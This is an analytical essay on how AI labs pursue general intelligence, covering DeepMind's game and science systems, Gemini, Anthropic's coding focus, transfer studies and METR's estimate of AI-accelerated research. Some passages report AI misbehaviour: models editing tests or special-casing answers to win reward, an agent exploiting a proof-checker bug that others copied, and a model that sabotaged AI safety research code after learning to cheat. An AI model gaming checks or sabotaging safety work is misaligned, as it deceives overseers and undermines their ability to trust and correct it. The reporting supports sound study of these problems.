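|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | – | Expert games, descriptions of the board, the rules and the result |
| AlphaGo Zero | Expert games and most descriptions of the board | The rules of Go, its symmetries and the result |
| AlphaZero | Adjustments specific to Go, such as its symmetries | The rules and result of each game |
| MuZero | The rules, for looking ahead | A working copy of each game to practise in, the available actions and the score |

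Each trained system in the table plays only one game. DeepMind trained a new AlphaZero network for each board game and a new MuZero network for each of its 60 games, so training on chess did not help a network learn Go. DeepMind had therefore made its method more general, but each trained system remained about as narrow as Deep Blue.

Whether that counts as progress towards AGI depends on what is meant to be general. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 14 researchers mostly at the company, discuss the question in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They point out that AIXI, the idealised agent that is optimal on average over all computable problems, is a learning algorithm. It should therefore be compared with a model's architecture and training procedure, not with a finished model. By that standard, the AlphaGo line is direct work on general intelligence, though it looks much less direct if the goal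 is one system that can play chess, read a contract and remember both.

The method also worked outside games. DeepMind used MuZero to compress online video and a version of AlphaZero to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. But people first had to express each problem as a game with a score, such as the size of the video file or the number of multiplications. MuZero scored zero on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. Most real-life problems are more like that game than like Go. Silver has since left to found a company that still relies on learning from experience.

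### Gato and the question of transfer

In 2022 DeepMind took the opposite approach and built Gato, a single network with many skills. *A Generalist Agent*, by Scott Reed and colleagues, describes how one set of about 1.2 billion parameters could chat, caption photographs, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm, among 604 tasks in all.

Gato is a transformer, like GPT-3, so the team had to turn every kind of data into a single sequence. They split text into fragments and gave each a number below 32,000. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which a small network converted into the form the transformer uses. Button presses were already whole numbers. For continuous quantities, such as the movement of a robot's joint, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal steps and numbered these from 32,000 upwards. A robot's experience then becomes a camera image,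 some joint positions, an action, the next image and so on. Gato learned to predict the text and actions in such sequences.

Gato learned to act mostly by imitating recordings of specialised agents, which DeepMind had trained separately for most of the games and simulated tasks. It reached at least half of the specialised agent's score on more than 450 of the tasks. It stacked unfamiliar block shapes successfully in 50% of attempts, against 49% for a comparable system built only for stacking. But it reached average human performance on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size that DeepMind trained only on Atari did so on 44.

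Nando de Freitas, a senior member of the team, wrote on Twitter that "the Game is Over" and that the rest was a matter of scale. Critics replied that Gato resembled a collection of specialists combined in one model. The Atari comparison supports them, since adding hundreds of other tasks seems to have made Gato worse at the games. A larger network might have learned all the tasks without this loss, but that would show only that the skills can coexist in one model.

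To test whether Gato could transfer what it had learned to new tasks, Reed's team held back four tasks from its training and then gave it a few examples of each. The earlier training clearly helped on some of these, but not on an Atari boxing game, whose images looked very different from the rest of Gato's data. Gato showed some transfer between related tasks but little sign of a general ability that carried over to everything.

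Google DeepMind found better evidence a year later with RT-2, a robot controller built from a model trained on images and text from the web. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which was trained mainly on robot data. It could choose a rock as an improvised hammer, for example. RT-2 was also far larger, so the web training may not explain the whole gain. Still, the results suggested that a broad model of language and images was a better starting point for many skills than a collection of recorded games.

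### Gemini becomes the main programme

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, which the 2020 AGI survey had left out because its work seemed mainly narrow. Google announced that the merged laboratory's most important technical projects would begin with "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models". These models, which handle several kinds of data, became Gemini. A year later Google's *Building for our AI future* credited the merger with speeding up their development. The team that makes the Gemini app then joined the laboratory, partly so that users' experience would feed back into training, according to Google's *The AI opportunity*.

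Google publishes no breakdown of Google DeepMind's staff or computing power, so one can only estimate Gemini's share from indirect evidence. The technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 contributors, while the main paper on AlphaFold 2 has 34 authors. This exaggerates the difference because the Gemini list includes people elsewhere in Google and people who helped only briefly. But a ratio of about a hundred to one still strongly suggests that Gemini is a much larger effort.

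Press reports also suggest that the laboratory measures itself largely by how one model compares with its rivals. For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) interviewed three current engineers and a former employee, who described 60-hour weeks. The engineers blamed delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on the company's failure to prioritise programming skills, and Google acknowledged that it needed to improve there. These accounts come from a few unhappy people during a bad summer, and Google has since released Gemini 4.

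In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was moving from chief executive to chairman. 9to5Google (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took charge of Gemini, frontier research and the app. Hassabis will concentrate on AGI research and strategy with a small number of direct collaborators, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026). The thousands of people working on Gemini are building the system that is far more likely to become general, even though only Hassabis's small group has AGI in its job description.

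### AlphaFold as a deliberately narrow programme

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. It begins by searching databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

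The network then repeatedly updates its estimates of how each pair of amino acids is related in space. John Jumper and his team designed these updates to use the fact that the distances between three points constrain each other. If A is 5 units from B and B is 4 units from C, then A can be at most 9 units from C. The final part of the network places each amino acid in three dimensions, and the network runs several times on its own output to refine the result. In the 2020 round of a contest to predict unpublished structures, AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. The next best method's median error was almost three times as large.

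Jumper's team built as much biology and geometry into AlphaFold as they found useful, whereas the systems from AlphaGo to MuZero relied on progressively less human knowledge. The later AlphaFold 3 covers more kinds of molecule, including DNA and many drugs, with fewer specialised components. But even complete success would mean only predicting every molecular structure correctly, which would not make any version generally intelligent. This narrow goal was deliberate, and it means AlphaFold fails the method test.

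It was also one of many such projects. In November 2025, Google DeepMind listed 13 scientific projects on its home page, in fields from genetics to nuclear fusion. Some of these were already hybrids. AlphaEvolve, for example, uses Gemini models to propose computer programs, tests the programs automatically, and develops the best ones further.

Hassabis pursues both kinds of work mainly because he wants to use AI for science and medicine. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* quotes his view that "the No. 1 application of AI should be to improve human health", and reports that he will now spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold. DeepMind's early slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, but AlphaFold shows that AI can help medicine before the first step is complete.

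There is also a technical case for building both. A general model can use a specialised one as a tool, so its developers don't have to train it on millions of protein structures and risk making it worse at something else. Gato's results on Atari suggest that this trade-off can be real. But a company with two programmes must divide its computing power and its best people between them, and it can lose those people to a company with only one. Nolan reports that Jumper and two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, have left for Anthropic.

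### What the company's researchers think is missing

*From AGI to ASI* is the fullest public account of how some of the company's senior researchers expect AI to develop. They include Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, and Legg. The paper defines AGI as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, a standard from an earlier DeepMind scale of levels. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

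Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could operate at the same time:

- **Scaling** means continuing to increase computing power, model size and data.
- **A paradigm shift** would replace the present approach with a different kind of network or training.
- **Collectives** of many AGI agents could together achieve what none could alone, as companies and markets do with people.
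- **Recursive improvement** means that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

Tim Genewein's essay for general readers, *What comes after AGI?* (November 2026), keeps all four. It appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which the company set up to study the consequences of AGI. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an earlier essay for the institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) give collectives a larger role and suggest that AGI itself may arrive as a society of agents.

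The four pathways start from AGI, so the scaling pathway is not a claim that scaling leads to AGI. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm is insufficient for human-level AGI, even with further training, tools and extra computing power when people use the model. They say it lacks a much longer working memory, continual learning, and reliable decision-making in environments that respond to what the system does.

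Genewein and colleagues call the likely solutions "evolutions" of the paradigm rather than a fresh start, because large research groups already work on these problems with the most capable models. They think the paradigm may develop fairly smoothly into AGI and beyond, more by adding parts than by removing them. This view is close to the scaling hypothesis, which allows for modest additions, though continual learning would be a large one.

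Their theoretical argument supports the same conclusion. AIXI combines a universal predictor with planning, and pretraining on varied data can be seen as a rough, practical approximation of the predictor. Reinforcement learning and search might then supply the planning. Genewein and colleagues call such arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", which is fair, because a method can approach an ideal in principle but still need an impossible amount of computing power to get close.

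Genewein and colleagues also describe problems that might force a more radical change. One is the difficulty of learning to act from recordings of someone else. For example, a model learning to drive from video may see a driver brake for a child who is outside the camera's view. The model cannot know why the driver braked, and may learn to brake at random. Gato also learned from recordings, but mostly of programs that had the same view of the task as it did. Other problems include false statements, instructions hidden in the text that models read, and models' poor estimates of their own uncertainty. Newer models do better on all of these, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the improvement will continue.

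Running AI systems in large numbers becomes more promising once AGI exists. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. Even if no single system became cleverer than a person, a company could run millions of them, and the group might be superhuman. That depends on how well such a group can divide its work, which nobody yet knows.

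Genewein and colleagues use AlphaZero as their example of recursive improvement through data, because its search kept producing better moves for the next version to learn from. The same loop could work for language models, but most problems lack a measure of success as clear as winning at Go. They call this the evaluation problem. They describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others protested and organised a boycott. Training the next model on every proof the checker accepted would have taught it to cheat.

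### Hassabis's view of the remaining gaps

Hassabis wrote to staff in August that AGI felt "close at hand", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In October he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that it could arrive by 2028 or perhaps 2029, as reported in 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), which adds that his company still has several technical limits to overcome.

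The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* summarises his remarks on the company's podcast, where he named continual learning and world models as two of the gaps. A world model predicts how surroundings will change, including in response to the system's own actions. MuZero learned a separate, small one for each game. A general system would need one that also covers kitchens, laboratories and other people, for which nobody can supply a perfect simulation to practise in.

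In another podcast, Google DeepMind's *The future of intelligence*, Hassabis said that the company divides its effort about equally between scaling and innovation, and that "you're going to need both to get to AGI". Innovation would also include a new way for Gemini to remember things, so half the company is not necessarily working on specialised science. His position is further from the pure scaling view than that of OpenAI's Greg Brockman, though his forecast is only slightly later.

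Hassabis also sets a higher standard. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that he defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and proposes an "Einstein test" for it, in which an AI with only the knowledge available in the early 1900s would have to come up with general relativity. Genewein and colleagues discuss the same test as a possible mark of superintelligence, which fits their definitions better because the median person would fail it.

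Genewein and colleagues have a related worry, which their colleague Alexander Lerchner calls the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from concepts people have already worked out, such as force and cause, and might be unable to form new ones from raw observation. They think it highly improbable that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to relativity. They accept that AI has proved new theorems and found surprising moves in Go, but argue that it did so within frameworks people had provided.

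The Einstein test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1915 than developers now use for pretraining, so a model might fail more from a lack of training text than from a lack of originality. If a model passed, its developers would have to show that its training data contained no later physics.

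## Anthropic, coding and the question of transfer

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the term AGI imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction, so in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he described "powerful AI" instead. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. It would work by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks, as a good employee would, and its owner could run millions of copies.

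This is a more demanding standard than Google DeepMind's, which compares a system with the median person. But Anthropic is more ambivalent about the goal than OpenAI. In September 2026 Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

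Anthropic has put unusual weight on programming. Its study of how people used Claude in 2025 classed 36% of conversations in the Claude app as computing and mathematical work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and academic researchers, classed only 4.2% of messages as programming. The two studies used different categories, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Anthropic is therefore a good test of the criticism that frontier labs train many narrow skills and present the collection as general ability. If the criticism is right, training a model on code should improve little except its coding, and every other kind of work will need its own training.

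### How a training environment works

In a 2025 review quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls reinforcement learning on checkable tasks the "de facto new major stage" of training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, writes that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. Much of that training takes place in environments, which each combine a task, tools, an automatic check and a reward.

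Suppose an engineer wants to train a model to repair software. She searches the history of an open-source calendar program for a bug fix and finds one that stopped birthdays on 29 February from disappearing. She restores the program to its state just before the fix and puts it in a container, an isolated software environment that she can copy and reset in seconds. She gives the model the original user complaint as its task, along with commands to read files, edit them and run the program. The model issues a command, sees the result and issues another, until it declares the job finished or reaches a limit.

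The programmers who fixed the bug also wrote tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one. After each attempt, the environment runs these tests and all the older ones, to check that the model hasn't broken something else while fixing the birthdays. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The engineer has to choose tasks of the right difficulty. The training program compares each attempt with the average of its group, so the model learns nothing when all the attempts fail or all succeed. A model with a 1% chance of fixing the bug will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time, wasting the computing power. She also has to prevent cheating. The model might edit the tests, or write code that gives the right answer only for the dates they contain. She can hide the tests until the attempt is over and add more dates, but training for reward tends to turn up any loopholes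 she has missed.

Programming suits this method because public projects already contain millions of past changes, many with tests, and an attempt takes minutes. *SWE-smith* (2025), by John Yang and colleagues, produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, largely by breaking working code on purpose. Mathematics is simpler still, since checking the answer to many problems requires only a known answer. Negotiating a sale, by contrast, may take months and can't be rerun with the same customer from the same starting point, and experts may disagree about whether the outcome was good.

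Labs are extending the method to office work, where a check might compare a spreadsheet's totals with known values but could not easily test whether the assumptions behind them were sensible. Frontier labs do not publish what they spend on environments, but The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. If the company went ahead, that would be a serious commitment, equal to about a thirteenth of the $13 billion it raised that month.

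### Would a general learner need all this training?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel treats such spending as evidence that AGI is not close (Patel, 2025). He describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for training models in skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People can learn new software on the job without having rehearsed it. Patel argues that if models will soon do the same, it is pointless to train these skills in beforehand, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

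Patel gives the example of a biologist who studies slides and must decide whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a standard problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist has many other small tasks that change daily. An employer values her because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

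He also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the present method to the expert systems of earlier decades. Companies used to pay specialists to help turn their reasoning into rules. Now they pay doctors and scientists to write questions, model answers and explanations, then train a network on them. The comparison describes the labour well but understates one difference. A trained network may use what it has learned elsewhere, whereas a rule in an expert system applied only to the cases its author had foreseen.

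One reply is that teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but rejects it for the company-specific knowledge that most jobs require.

A reader who replied to the essay suggested that notes could supply this knowledge. A model trained in enough varied environments might acquire a general habit of exploring unfamiliar situations and recording what it finds. The reader also proposed that a large group of agents could learn collectively even if each one learned slowly. Thousands of copies would notice which skills they lacked, build environments to teach those skills, and train the next model. They might need a thousand times as much experience as a person and still learn faster, except at tasks such as winning a war, which they could not practise in a thousand places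 at once.

The first of these suggestions looks better than it did in 2025, because Epoch AI has since found that newer models improve substantially at an unfamiliar board game by keeping notes. But playing a game for some hours is still very different from working in a laboratory for a year.

Patel's own forecast also weakens his dilemma. He expects learning on the job to arrive gradually and to take another five to ten years to reach human level. A company that shared this view would have good reason to train useful skills into its models in the meantime, since it could sell them now. Its spending shows that it does not expect a complete solution within the next month, but is weak evidence of what it expects after that.

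### Does training on mathematics improve anything else?

Experiments offer better evidence than spending. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models with the models they were built from. They used four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning, such as science and programming, and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Many models that improved at mathematics did not improve elsewhere, and some got worse.

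These models differed in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. It trained copies of one pretrained model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. Some copies learned by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reaching the right answer. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent. The middle column of results shows the better of the imitation models.

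| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The model learned mathematics with both methods, but imitation made it worse at programming and following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved its scores on all eight tests outside mathematics, including the three that the table omits.

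Huan and colleagues summarise this with a Transferability Index. For each test they divide the gain by the original score, so a rise from 10 to 28.2 counts as 1.82. They average these relative gains within each group and divide the result by the average for mathematics. An index of zero means no transfer, and 100% means the other tests improved as much, in relative terms, as mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the index was about 80% on other reasoning tests and 29% on tests that need little reasoning.

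The index overstates the result. Planning and CoQA each account for nearly nine-tenths of the relative gain in their respective groups, because the original model scored so low on both. A model that scores only 10% may be failing to answer in the required form, and training can correct that without making it much better at planning. Imitation raised the planning score even further, which supports this explanation. The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are more convincing evidence of transfer, though instruction-following improved by less than one point.

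Reinforcement learning may transfer better because the model learns from its own attempts, so training adjusts things it already does, whereas imitation pushes it towards another model's way of writing. Measurements of the models' internal activity partly support this explanation. On mathematics questions, imitation shifted this activity more than twice as far from the original as reinforcement learning did. On the tests that need little reasoning, the two methods shifted it almost equally far, although the models' scores differed most there. A second measure, based on the probabilities the models assign to each possible next word, separates the two methods more clearly.

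#### Studies of other skills

Tianzhe Chu and colleagues found a similar contrast in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), using a card game in which the player must make 24 from four cards. Every picture card counted as 10 during training, but jacks, queens and kings counted as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while imitation lowered it to 3.4%. This is a modest test of transfer, however, because only one rule changed, and even reinforcement learning produced only a small gain.

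The charge against the labs depends more on whether training in one subject helps in a distant one. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained models on six kinds of problem. The models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, when trained on other subjects. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only when trained on those directly. If this pattern holds generally, the benefits of reinforcement learning transfer mainly to areas where the model already has plenty of knowledge, and least to the unfamiliar areas where a general system would most need help.

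*SWE-RL* (2025), by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues at Meta, also provides direct evidence on code. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to repair software, rewarding it according to how closely its change resembled the one programmers had made. The model also improved at mathematics and general language understanding, which the training did not cover. A comparison model that learned by imitation got worse on average. This contradicts the claim that training on code improves only code, but does not show how far the benefits extend.

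### From small open models to the largest ones

Small open models are useful for these experiments because a university team can change one thing and hold everything else constant. Frontier labs rarely publish such comparisons, and outsiders who find that a new Claude is better at law cannot tell whether training on code helped or whether Anthropic bought legal training environments.

Still, results from a small model trained only on mathematics may understate how widely skills transfer in frontier models. A larger model is pretrained on more subjects, so it may transfer more widely if transfer depends on existing knowledge, as Cheng's results suggest. It also has more room for new skills alongside old ones. Frontier labs train on a mix of many kinds of task, which helps prevent the forgetting found in Huan's imitation models.

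However, Qwen models, which many of these studies use, can respond strangely to reinforcement learning. Rulin Shao and colleagues showed in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that an earlier Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when its rewards were random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct. Random rewards generally did not help models from other families. Some of Qwen's apparent learning may therefore come from drawing out habits it acquired in pretraining, which could also explain a gain on a second subject.

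Anthropic's own research provides an example of transfer at a frontier lab. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat in programming environments, then trained it in some of the company's real environments that they knew were open to such cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated situations. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Training on code had changed more than the model's programming. But the model had transferred a disposition rather than a skill, and a tendency to cheat may spread more easily than competence in law or medicine.

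Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of general capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, a change that came at about the time reasoning models appeared. A related Epoch AI analysis found acceleration on three measures, but warns that these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which labs have deliberately targeted. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual data without external tools, a set-up that recent training has not emphasised. Epoch AI had little early data for that test, so it could have missed a change. Even so, the results roughly fit the idea that models improve most at what labs train them to do, with some benefit elsewhere.

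The charge is therefore too strong if it means that the skills remain separate, but it is a reasonable warning about how far they transfer. It is strongest for unfamiliar work with no clear answer, which has few training environments of its own and the weakest evidence of transfer.

### Coding as a way to speed up AI research

Anthropic's emphasis on programming could lead to general intelligence even if coding skill transfers poorly to other fields. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. A model that does this well can help find better training methods, and its successor can help find better ones still. On this argument, the first model doesn't need to be trained in law or biology, as long as it helps invent a system that can learn them.

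Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the case with internal figures. In June 2026 the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025, and agents could delegate hours of work to other agents. Fortune (2026) adds that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and tools. Anthropic considers it possible but not inevitable that this trend will lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

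Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, estimated how much research output rises when code output rises eightfold, since the two need not rise equally. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he found that every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption is doubtful because a program that takes almost no effort to write can easily be longer than it needs to be.

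Patel rejects the whole argument. He finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build a human-like learner, which people have failed to do for most of a century. He also asks why labs would teach models to make PowerPoint slides if they expected to automate research soon, but slides bring in revenue that pays for the research. His first objection has been weaker since OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people credit a large swarm of AI agents with the solution, according to the introduction to *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), an article by the futurist Ramez Naam. AI evidently does not have to learn as a child does to solve a problem that people had long failed to solve. But a mathematical result is easier to check than a theory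 of learning, which has to pass expensive experiments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it access to their models. Over about 11 weeks, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team also interviewed about 15 employees.

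METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes were probably more important at the start, in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year.

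According to Lorica, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate also depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only the released models could describe the same record as a single jump at the launch of Mythos, with no other change of pace.

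Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers can therefore check the main public measurement but not much of the reasoning about its cause, though METR disclosed where the redactions affected its conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

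#### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates what a doubling of the rate of progress would imply for researchers. She treats progress as the product of better methods and more computing power. If each had contributed half of the old growth rate, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If methods had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

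New methods in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Finding methods at three times the pace then takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for her uncertainty about the first step, she gets a range of four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first, and keeping up a faster pace takes more and more work.

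Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement with Cotra's answer is suggestive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and her answer depends heavily on the square root. If experiments mattered less than she assumes, the doubling would need a much smaller gain in labour.

#### A different explanation

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, responded to METR with a simpler account. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused the change. Most people attribute it to reinforcement learning on reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up at the time, but did show a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was going through the same transition a year later.

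This explanation fits the public scores well, and METR partly accepts it, giving causes other than AI more weight in late 2025. The two accounts differ over what is sustaining the pace now. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement or wait to see how the pace changes. Anthropic's progress should settle at its new rate if the speed-up came from a one-time change of method, but accelerate again if AI assistance is driving it and keeps improving.

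### Naam's doubts about the loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts that the process can sustain itself. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger. As a simplified example, suppose a model improves by 10 units and its help with research produces 2 more. Those 2 units produce another 0.4, and so on, with each gain smaller than the last, for a total of 12.5. The process would sustain itself only if each round produced at least as much as the one before, which here would require feedback five times as strong.

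His most concrete evidence comes from OpenAI. In the follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he recalls that token use per researcher there had grown 124-fold, while experiments per researcher had grown only 1.6-fold. Much of the extra activity evidently did not lead to more research. He also argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones.

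Naam wrote both articles before METR published its assessment, and he said he would revise his view as better data arrived. One of his reasons, that there was no sign of runaway progress, is now weaker. His other reasons still hold, because a loop can double the pace of progress and still fade. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks a doubling without an obvious shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, but that the shortage could still appear later.

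The argument for coding as a route to AGI does not depend on a runaway loop. Patel thought in December 2025 that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. If research moved twice as fast, it would take two and a half to five. That calculation assumes the speed-up applies to this problem as well as to the well-specified tasks METR measured, but learning over months in a real job is among the least well-specified problems in AI research.

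## General models against specialised systems in mathematics, biology and weather

If frontier labs were only scaling narrow systems, their general-purpose models should lose to systems built for a single job. Researchers have tried both kinds on several problems, so the results can be compared. A win for a general-purpose model would be evidence against the idea that each subject needs its own design, but it would not prove that the model can do everything, since its developers may have trained it especially hard on the subject being tested.

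Mathematics allows the closest comparison, because Google DeepMind attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad with specialised systems in 2024 and with a general-purpose model in 2025. The contest gives top school mathematicians from around the world six problems, worth seven points each, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions.

### Two specialists at the 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof, the first of the two specialised systems, writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. To prove a statement, a Lean user applies commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. For example, to prove that some prime number is larger than n, the user can apply a tactic that introduces p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The user must then show that p is prime and that p is larger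 than n. p must be larger than n because dividing n! + 1 by any whole number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaProof turns formal proof into a game like those AlphaZero learned to play. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a search tries the most promising ones. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so training favours short proofs. When a goal splits into parts, AlphaProof must prove all of them but loses points only for the longest. If one part needs three tactics and another needs seven, it loses seven points.

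A chess program can train from the same starting position every game, but AlphaProof needed many different problems, and people had written too few in Lean. The team therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language, which produced some 80 million Lean statements. Even inaccurate translations were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. The main reinforcement learning took about 80,000 processor-days.

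For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before returning to the original. On past Olympiad problems outside geometry, it solved 33.2% with two processor-minutes per problem and 43.7% with 12 processor-hours. It solved 58.3% with 500 processor-days of extra training per problem.

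The other system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled only geometry. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that it uses a special language for statements such as "these two lengths are equal". A symbolic engine applies fixed rules to the known facts until it can derive nothing new. Many proofs need a point that is not in the original diagram, so a language model suggests points to add.

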